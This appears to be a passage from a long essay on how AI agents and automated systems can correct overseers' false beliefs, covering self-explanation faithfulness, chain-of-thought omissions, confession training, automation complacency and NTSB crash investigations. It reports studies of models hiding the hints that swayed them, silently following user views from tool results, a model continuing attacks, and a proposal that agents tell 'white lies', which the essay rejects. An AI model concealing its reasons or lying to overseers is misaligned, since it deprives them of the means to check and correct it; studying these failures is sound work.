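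They tested this rule in simulated homes. Nine existing AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always stayed silent. None intervened at the right time in more than about 12% of the cases that called for it. The researchers' own system, which keeps a record of each person's beliefs, intervened at the right time in about 36% of those cases and stayed silent in 99.9% of the cases that needed no help. But it completed only 14% of the tasks, and none without that record. Newer models might do better.

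Waiting makes sense for a household helper, since David loses only a few moments and people don't want a robot that comments on everything. It works much less well with a supervisor. The commander's false belief that the corridor is clear causes no delay until a rescue crew reaches the rubble. If the commander has a one-in-five chance of sending a crew that way, and the crew would lose 15 minutes, staying silent wastes three minutes on average. A radio message would take half a minute of the commander's attention, so it is clearly worth sending.

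A commander's false belief about the robot's reasons may never stop the commander from acting. Someone who thinks the robot plans badly can easily take the controls, and that is what causes the harm. When the human is an overseer, the robot should therefore weigh the likely harm of the belief against the downside of interrupting, as a commander would expect a human colleague to do.

An agent could also explain each action just before it would look wrong. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that finds the first step where its plan differs from what the person expects. The robot gives just enough information to explain that step, then repeats the process later in the plan. The search robot would report the rubble as it reached the corridor, before the commander had time to form a false belief.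 To do this, it would need a good model of what the commander expects.

The researchers tested the method on people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. The instructions left out several facts, such as the need to calibrate the camera. Participants had to say which of the rover's 30 actions were questionable, and the researchers had inserted two random actions that really were:

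| When people received the explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned (two were wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| In steps, as it became relevant (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |
| In pieces, at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |

Splitting the explanation into arbitrary pieces worked less well than giving it all at the start, so the benefit did not come just from shorter messages. However, the researchers kept only the 94 of 150 participants who had spotted both random actions. The only errors left were needless doubts about sound actions, so the study cannot show whether well-timed explanations make people miss real faults.

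The order of the facts matters too. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019), in *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, describe Monica, whose friend Amy wants to go shopping. Monica says that her car is ready and that the rain will stop soon, and only then mentions that the shops are closed for a holiday. If she had started with the holiday, Amy would have changed her plan once and the other facts would have supported the new one. The paper's method looks for an order that keeps such changes small.

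In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) used explanations that people had given to learn which order people prefer. They report that explanations in this order improved performance and reduced mental effort.

### Instructions that rest on a mistake

AI agents on computers face a similar problem when a user's instruction rests on a false belief. Suppose a program stops with an error because it can't find a software package. The user assumes the package is missing and tells the agent to reinstall it. The package is actually installed, but in a different environment from the one the program is running in. If the agent follows the instruction and reinstalls the package in the same place, the error will remain.

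In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with coding agents and judged that about 47% of the instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The researchers then built 390 test cases from material on software, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the users' mistaken beliefs and requests.

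They tested six models in two ways. In one, the model simply had to help the user, and a separate request asked what the user believed. In the other, the model had to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer. The second method gave better solutions in 22 of 24 comparisons. These are the average scores out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol across the four subjects:

| What the model had to do | Identifying the belief | Solving the problem |
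|---|---|---|
| Answer the two requests separately | 46 | 24 |
| Infer the belief and use it | 55 | 37 |
| The same, after seeing five turns of conversation | 66 | 60 |
| The same, after seeing ten turns | 69 | 68 |

Telling the model to reason step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, raised its solution score only to 26. So the improvement came mostly from considering the user rather than from extra reasoning. The larger gains from conversation are harder to interpret, because the added turns also contained clues to the real problem.

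A wrong guess about what a user believes can hurt a model's performance. When Ruan and colleagues gave the models a description of some other user's beliefs and background, they scored lower on average than models given no description. The scoring was done by a language model that was itself one of the six under test, but its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.

### Feedback from someone who misread the behaviour

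An overseer's false belief can also affect what an agent learns. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so people approved and their feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting feedback to what the person believed the AI had done. If the training system knew that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, it could learn that they value grasping. The paper represents behaviour as a list of features, each with a value to the person:

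true value = sum of (amount of each feature present × its value)

feedback = sum of (amount of each feature the person believes is present × its value)

A simplified version of their coding example shows the difference. A person gives working code a score of 1 because they haven't noticed its security flaw. A system that assumes the person saw the flaw will infer that working code with a flaw is worth 1. If it has already learned that working code is worth 1, it will infer that flaws don't reduce the code's value. A system that models the person's belief learns nothing about flaws from this score. If the person then notices a flaw in other working code and scores it −4, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −5.

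The method can tolerate mistakes, but people have to recognise each important kind of problem at least sometimes. It also needs a model of people's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest instructing an AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of that model, which might share people's blind spots. They call these ideas preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments.

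The proposal improves what the AI learns but leaves the person's false belief in place. Letting an agent treat its overseer's interventions the same way would also be risky. If the "rubble" is really a shadow, the commander is right to take control and drive down the corridor. A robot that attributed the intervention to the commander's ignorance of the rubble would learn nothing from the correction.

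### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about reasons

Most of this research concerns what people believe about the world, such as where an apple is, whether a package is missing, or whether a hand is holding a ball. Lang and Forré come closer to the overseer's problem, but they model beliefs about what an AI did, not why it did it. The wheelchair robot infers what users believe about its knowledge and abilities, but not yet what they believe about its goals.

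The methods may not carry over easily to beliefs about why a robot acts as it does. A robot can often work out where David thinks the apple is from what he has seen. But a robot that knew exactly what the commander had seen and what was on the commander's map still couldn't tell how the commander explained the detour. It would also have to know how competent the commander thinks it is. In the earlier calculation, a commander who expected some waste thought bad planning was the most likely explanation, while one who expected an efficient robot favoured room B.

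Researchers could test whether an agent can tell what its overseer believes by having people supervise a robot and regularly report, in private, why they think it is acting as it is. At the same moments, the robot would estimate their beliefs using only what it could normally observe. The researchers would count how many false beliefs the robot detected before the person acted on them, and how often it attributed a false belief to someone who didn't hold it.

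Some of the false beliefs should fit the robot's behaviour well enough that nobody is puzzled. In some trials, the person should be right and the robot wrong, to check that the robot doesn't treat every disagreement as the person's mistake. The robot should also have to beat a simple rule, such as reporting the main reason for every detour. If it can't, designers could use the rule instead of a model of the overseer's beliefs.

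## Does the agent know and report its own reasons?

An agent could know exactly what its overseer believes and still fail to correct a false belief if it is wrong about its own reasons. The second view relies on the agent to supply the true reason, but supporters of the fourth view doubt that many agents can.

The search robot can identify its own reasons because its planning program works from a list of facts that includes the rubble. The program can delete that fact and plan again. If the new plan uses the corridor, the rubble was the reason for the detour.

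A language model has no such list to check, so its self-explanation may not match what produced its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

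Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what drove the decision. GPT-5.2's explanation was unfaithful, because the principle it gave would have kept the car going straight both times. People also make mistakes about their own reasons. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a parallel with 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

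### Testing an explanation by the predictions it allows

Researchers usually can't look up the true reason for a neural network's decision and compare it with the explanation. They can instead measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's behavior on a changed input.

Suppose a neural network drives the search robot, and an observer has seen it avoid a corridor that had both rubble and a damaged ceiling. The observer must predict which of ten other corridors it will avoid. Three contain rubble, one has a step, four have damaged ceilings and two are clear. The robot will avoid the four with rubble or a step and use the other six.

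| Explanation the observer receives | Observer's prediction | Correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It will use every corridor | 6 of 10 | |
| "I avoid rubble" | It will avoid the three with rubble | 9 of 10 | 0.75 |
| "I avoid damaged ceilings" | It will avoid the four with damaged ceilings | 2 of 10 | −1 |

The last column uses a formula from Mayne and colleagues:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

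For the explanation about rubble, this is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so the explanation removed three quarters of the observer's errors. The false explanation raised the errors from four to eight.

The score depends on which test cases are used, since both explanations would score the same if rubble and damaged ceilings always occurred together.

### How much self-explanations help

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it.

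The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The hospital staff similarly felt they understood their patrol robot better than they did. Some explanations also led people away from a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers.

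Explanations helped far more when language models made the predictions. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people had also judged, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Studies that use only models as predictors are therefore weak evidence about human overseers.

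That caution applies to Mayne and colleagues' study, the most favourable to self-explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, drawn mainly from real data on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. Each model decided one case and explained its decision, and five other models predicted what it would decide in the second case. Explanations from all 18 models helped, removing 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. The average reduction ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. But all five predictors were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations.

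The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, as expected if models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the borrowed ones removed 31.7%.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But little of the benefit depended on self-knowledge, since an outsider's explanation produced almost nine tenths of the improvement. An explanation can help simply by stating a sensible rule for diagnosing diabetes, if most models follow roughly that rule.

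In a second paper, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with *feature attributions*. These come from changing parts of the input to find out which ones most affect the answer, so they don't rely on the model's own account. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions:

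| Explanation given to the predictor | Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| Another model's fluent rewording of the attribution | About 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

An overseer who asks an agent why it did something gets an explanation written afterwards. Here, that explanation was much less useful than a sentence identified by testing.

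The chain of thought improved predictions the most, but much of what it contributed was information about the passage. In one case, it included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one, so the predictor could tell that the model would decline to answer a question about the Eastern office. The chain of thought still helped when Hong and Roth used one model's to predict the answers of the other two. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other models' answers.

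### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought can help with prediction and still omit what an overseer most needs to know. Researchers usually test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt and, if the model switches to the hinted answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In Anthropic's 2025 version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

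Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They did so least often when told they had given the same answer before (35.5%), and most often when told the answer had been taken from a database without permission (79.4%).

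The figures depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

What the overseer learns also depends on whether they read the reasoning or only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but in their final answer in only 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

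Agents get much of their information from tools, for example by searching a user's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes omissions more common. The researchers asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views. The evidence was in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the view. They counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm side without this evidence.

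The share of answers that silently follow the user's view is:

silent following = share that follow the view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision to do so)

If half of a model's answers follow the view, and its reasoning mentions this decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all its answers follow the view silently. Every model did this more often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Models also mentioned the decision less often when they had to infer the view. Instructing them to say where each piece of information came from reduced the difference between tools and messages in seven models but increased it in four. In some of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the model silently followed the user's message more often.

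*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that models not told to conceal anything tended to write out how they used a cue, even when they could have used it without mentioning it. But a mention may not show how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of reasoning affected the answer. When the prompt contained a cue, usually no single step made much difference, including the steps that mentioned the cue. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning during its attacks stated a belief that the target was simulated, but changing that belief did not stop the attacks.

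### Training models to report on themselves

Training might teach models to report their reasons if they don't do so naturally. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input, such as the names of cities. They used interpretability tools to get descriptions of many features in the model Llama-3.1-8B, then trained a copy of the model to produce such descriptions directly from the activity.

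On features left out of the training, the trained copy scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the tools' descriptions. The untrained model scored 40, and copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A much larger Llama model with the same kind of training scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers converted the smaller model's activity into a form the larger one could use. But a closely related model, Llama-3-8B, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, so the advantage may come more from similarity than from self-knowledge.

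*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly objects that a model's advantage in describing its own internal representations is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The model already works with those representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. An overseer doesn't need to settle that dispute if the reports are accurate. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer. This is closer to what an overseer wants to know, and models again explained themselves better than they explained other models.

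A model can report its internal state correctly even when the report doesn't depend on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes this "causal bypass" in models trained to report a simple internal signal. Ordinary training on correct reports produced the bypass, and changing the signal during training fixed it. Without that step, a report may be right only while the signal agrees with the model's other clues.

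Other results are mixed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained on a fixed set of explanations later described their own changed behaviour more accurately than those explanations did. This is encouraging because developers often update agents. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at working out their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than that of other models.

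Training can also encourage a model to admit faults. In a method that Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025, the model answers a request and then writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the original answer. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, but the training improved its honesty only modestly. A confession can reveal that an agent broke a rule without correctly explaining why.

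### Explanations learned from people's guesses

Some systems explain an agent's behavior without examining its reasons. Their designers show people what an agent did, ask them to explain it, and train a program on the answers. The program learns to produce the explanation an onlooker would give.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, found this problem when they interviewed ten people who worked with agents trained by trial and error. One developer's system for explaining an automated car reported that the car had sped up because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer did not believe the car could reason this way, and suspected that the road simply ran downhill. Another developer's system gave similar explanations for opposite actions in two similar situations. Wu and colleagues traced these faults to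 training on human observers' explanations, and called the problem "subjectivism".

This is particularly bad for an overseer with a false belief. If most people who watch the search robot wrongly think it plans badly, a program trained on their explanations will report that it plans badly. A commander who shares their mistake will then hear it repeated, apparently by the robot. Asking users whether the explanations are plausible won't reveal the problem, because the program learned from what people find plausible.

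Wu and colleagues built an alternative that hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much its choice changes. It then names the most influential object in a sentence, such as "the car braked because a pedestrian was moving to the right." The researchers altered ten of an automated car's decisions and asked seven developers to find them. The developers found 87% with the new system and 66% with one trained on people's explanations. The new system also let them edit what the agent saw, while the older one provided only text, so the difference may not be due entirely to the source of the explanations.

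### Convenient lies

An agent that knows its reason may still report a different one. The original method of model reconciliation requires every explanation to agree with the robot's own model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) examined what could happen without that rule.

In one scenario, a rescue worker takes a roundabout route through a damaged building, and a teammate with an old map asks why. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and a truthful explanation has to mention all of them. But one false statement, that a particular door is blocked, would explain the route equally well. A program that looks for the shortest explanation, without requiring it to be true, will give the false one.

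The argument for allowing such lies is that the teammates want the same outcome, the agent knows more, and they can exchange only a few words. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare it to a doctor withholding bad news or prescribing a placebo. They say whether such lies are right depends on how competent the agent is and how sure it can be of the consequences, and they note that deception can gradually destroy the trust it depends on. Medicine also aims to restore the patient's independence, and doctors and patients understand their unequal roles. Most relationships between people and machines lack that understanding.

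In an online study, 147 people considered the scenarios. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and a third imagined lying to a robot. People were fairly receptive to the lie about the door, especially those who imagined lying to a robot, about 60% of whom approved. Approval disappeared when people learned that the teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Across all scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against deception, and they judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a person who did so.

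An overseer has to judge whether the agent is right, while a teammate mainly needs to know enough to do their own part of the job. A true account of what the robot's sensors detected at least gives the commander something to check. The lie about the door directs the commander's attention elsewhere and may lead them to keep other crews away from a door they could use. The commander is also there to check the robot's judgments, including its judgment that a lie serves the greater good.

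The lie might pass a careless test of simulatability, because a false reason can support correct predictions until somebody clears the rubble. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether people want AI agents to tell white lies at all. For an agent with an overseer, there is a good case for keeping the original rule even when the true explanation is longer. Overseers are also the people most likely to replay the records and discover the lie, and the participants stopped approving of lying to humans in that situation.

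### An experiment with known reasons

Researchers could test how well agents report their reasons by training them to act for known reasons. They could train some copies of a coding agent to leave a file alone if it is old, and others to do so if a message retrieved by a tool says that the user is attached to it. In ordinary tasks, the old files would also be the ones the user is attached to, so all the copies would behave the same way. The researchers would change one factor at a time to confirm that the training had worked.

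Researchers would then ask each agent why it had left a file alone, and give its answer to people who had to predict what it would do with a new file that the user was attached to. A second group would make the same predictions using an explanation from a different model that had seen only the agent's ordinary behaviour. If the first group predicted no better than the second, the agent's explanation would tell its overseer nothing that an outsider couldn't guess.

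Some of the planted reasons should be ones people would rarely think of, like the rule about odd numbers of marines in the *StarCraft* study, because an agent that has only learned to give humanly plausible explanations would fail to report them. Other agents should receive a reward for hiding the reason, to test whether faithfulness in harmless cases carries over to cases where a model has something to hide, which Mayne and colleagues consider an important open question. If it doesn't carry over, overseers could use self-explanations to understand ordinary mistakes, but would need independent tests when an agent might benefit from hiding its reason.

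## Does the correction arrive before the harm?

Even an honest and accurate explanation cannot help an overseer who isn't paying attention or has no time left to act. All four views depend on the overseer having both attention and time. A commander who is busy with another crew may miss the search robot's report of rubble, or read it only after sending people into the corridor.

### Watching a machine that usually works

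*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, usually after it has run for a long time without trouble. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

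For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant routine caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for people with the changing one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some of the constant routines were poor, so people seem to have stopped checking because the routine's performance never changed, not simply because it was good.

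When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of routine. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. The review also covers *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded, or to follow wrong advice.

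Failures were much more common in the 1993 experiment than in most working systems, and rarity probably makes them harder to catch. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites two laboratory studies of road hazards. In one, half the scenes contained a hazard, and people could recognise it with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video. In the other, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw brief clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

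### Following a robot that had already failed

Seeing a machine fail may not make an overseer watch it more closely. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested a similar situation in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 people followed the robot's directions to an exit they had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

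In a small follow-up, the robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

The main experiment shows that a person can watch a machine fail and still rely on it minutes later. But because everyone followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether its earlier mistakes reduced their trust. Nor does it show that they thought the robot navigated well, since following an official-looking guide through a smoky corridor may have seemed safer than working out a route alone.

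In a later simulation by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), the robot and a crowd went in different directions. Explanations, even those with no useful information, made people more likely to follow the robot. The empty explanations in the meal-planning app had a similar effect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last six seconds:

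| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
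| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering turns the system off | Starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the design relied on the operator to brake.

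The safety driver had been streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB found that she knew how the system worked, so ignorance of her role does not explain the crash. The agency did not establish whether she expected the car to brake for a pedestrian.

Earlier in the trip, the system had warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded at the same speed, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would also have come too late. An alert when the radar first detected the woman might just have been enough, since the NTSB calculated that hard braking within 3.5 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. But the software classified the woman at that point as a vehicle outside the car's path, and alerts for every such object would sound almost constantly on a busy road.

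Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions. Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Two crashes with Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed. On certain highways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

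The Ford had issued two alerts for its driver to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Both were triggered by where he was looking, and neither warned him about the Honda. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for one second in total, over three glances. He spent the rest looking at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system would issue an alert only after he had looked away for five seconds straight, and a glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classified him as attentive until impact.

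The driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", but his lawyer declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. The investigators inferred that he understood BlueCruise, because he had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and had discussed the system knowledgeably with Ford. They blamed distraction and overreliance.

He may still have had a false belief about what the car would do. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake for no reason. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention this limit. The evidence does not settle whether the driver expected the car to slow down for the Honda or knew about the limit and stopped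 watching. In the first case, telling him about the limit might have changed how he drove. In the second, better monitoring of his attention would have been more useful.

Eight days later, a second Ford using BlueCruise killed two people who had stopped on a highway in Philadelphia. Its driver had been drinking and was probably looking at a phone held in front of her, so the monitoring system recorded that she was watching the road. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had alerted her to look at the road. Its system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the NTSB could not tell whether the warning reached her. She estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the car was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

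Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Aircraft designers gave Woods and Sarter a similar answer when pilots misunderstood their cockpits.

### How much time an overseer has

An overseer has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. For a driver approaching a stationary vehicle, the time available before braking must begin is:

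time to start braking = distance to the vehicle ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The last term allows for the car's stopping distance. Assuming the car could brake at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typical on a dry road, the San Antonio driver had about ten seconds from when the Honda came into view. At the second alert he still had about six.

At 71 mph, the Philadelphia driver would have had about 3.4 seconds to correct any mistake about what the car would do, assuming no traffic blocked her view. At the speed limit, she would have had 6.9 seconds, about twice as long.

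The time available varies enormously between settings:

| Setting | Time available |
|---|---|
| A person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a factory robot two metres away | 1.25 seconds before reaching it |
| The Uber car in Tempe, after the road straightened | 1.9 seconds to start braking |
| The Ford in San Antonio | About 10 seconds to start braking |
| The Airbus at Nagoya | 18 seconds while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to its limit |
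| A coding agent deletes files | Often less than a second once the command starts, but no fixed limit if it waits for approval |
| The *Royal Majesty* | More than 30 hours |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over driving from automation. They found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average, and longer when using a handheld device. But a person can take the wheel before understanding the situation, so takeover time leaves out part of what an overseer has to do.

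How long someone looks away also matters. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. Drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had glanced for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often.

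When a person has too little time to respond, designers can make the machine act by itself. A factory robot can stop when someone crosses a light beam. From September 2029, an American rule will require most new cars to brake automatically for stationary vehicles, and to avoid hitting them at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. Based on the injury data it cites, that would lower the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Automatic braking doesn't correct the driver's false belief, but it makes that belief much less dangerous.

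The *Royal Majesty* case shows that more time does not guarantee a correction. In Yan's coding-agent incidents, users also noticed trouble only after the agent had begun to act.

### When to give the correction

Suppose a crew will enter the blocked corridor in 25 seconds. The robot sends a message about the rubble, and the commander needs 8 seconds to notice it, 12 to understand it, 5 to choose a response and 5 to radio the crew. That makes 30 seconds, which is too long. Designers could try four remedies:

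| Remedy | How it would work here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation before the task | The commander learns that detours often mean a blocked route, which cuts understanding to 4 seconds and the total to 22 | Designers must predict what the commander will misunderstand |
| Alert during the task | A sound cuts noticing to 2 seconds and the total to 24 | False alarms |
| Review afterwards | The team learns from the recording before its next mission | It comes too late for this crew |
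| Pause for confirmation | The system holds the order to the crew until the commander has checked the route | Delay and habitual approval |

**Explanation before the task.** People can study an explanation given before the task without a deadline, as the *StarCraft* players did with their tutorial. But someone who knows what to watch for can still stop watching, as the Uber operator did. She knew her role, and Uber's training included pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. An explanation given at the start may also help less than one given when it becomes relevant, as in the Mars rover study.

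An alert during a task works best when the person already knows what to do. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the Ford twice alerted its driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds both times. When it later alerted him to look at the road, he still had to find and understand the hazard himself. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions as well as long ones, and distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it.

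More sensitive alerts bring more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, report that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect automation, and that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the real problem is. Suppose a car's sensors assess 10,000 objects, and ten are stopped vehicles in its path. A system that detects nine of them and wrongly reacts to 1% of the other objects will produce about 100 false alarms and nine real ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to ten but detect only six of the stopped vehicles. Drivers would have more reason to trust each alarm but would get no warning of the other four vehicles.

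An agent's movements can sometimes alert people silently, as they did with the distracted pedestrians in the hallway study, but an overseer learns much less from them.

**Review afterwards.** A review doesn't interrupt anyone, and it can examine causes that nobody could work out in a few seconds. One review led Uber to make major changes to its software. But a review depends on somebody finding out about the failure and having a record of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. In the San Antonio car, the main BlueCruise recorder had saved nothing about the crash. The NTSB published its findings two years after the crashes, and other drivers had plenty of opportunity to make the same mistake in the meantime.

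Pausing for confirmation can remove the deadline if waiting is safe. A coding agent can wait an hour before deleting a folder, but a car at highway speed cannot wait for its driver to confirm that it should brake. BlueCruise slows the car if the driver ignores a series of alerts, sometimes to a complete stop, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, as the Honda was.

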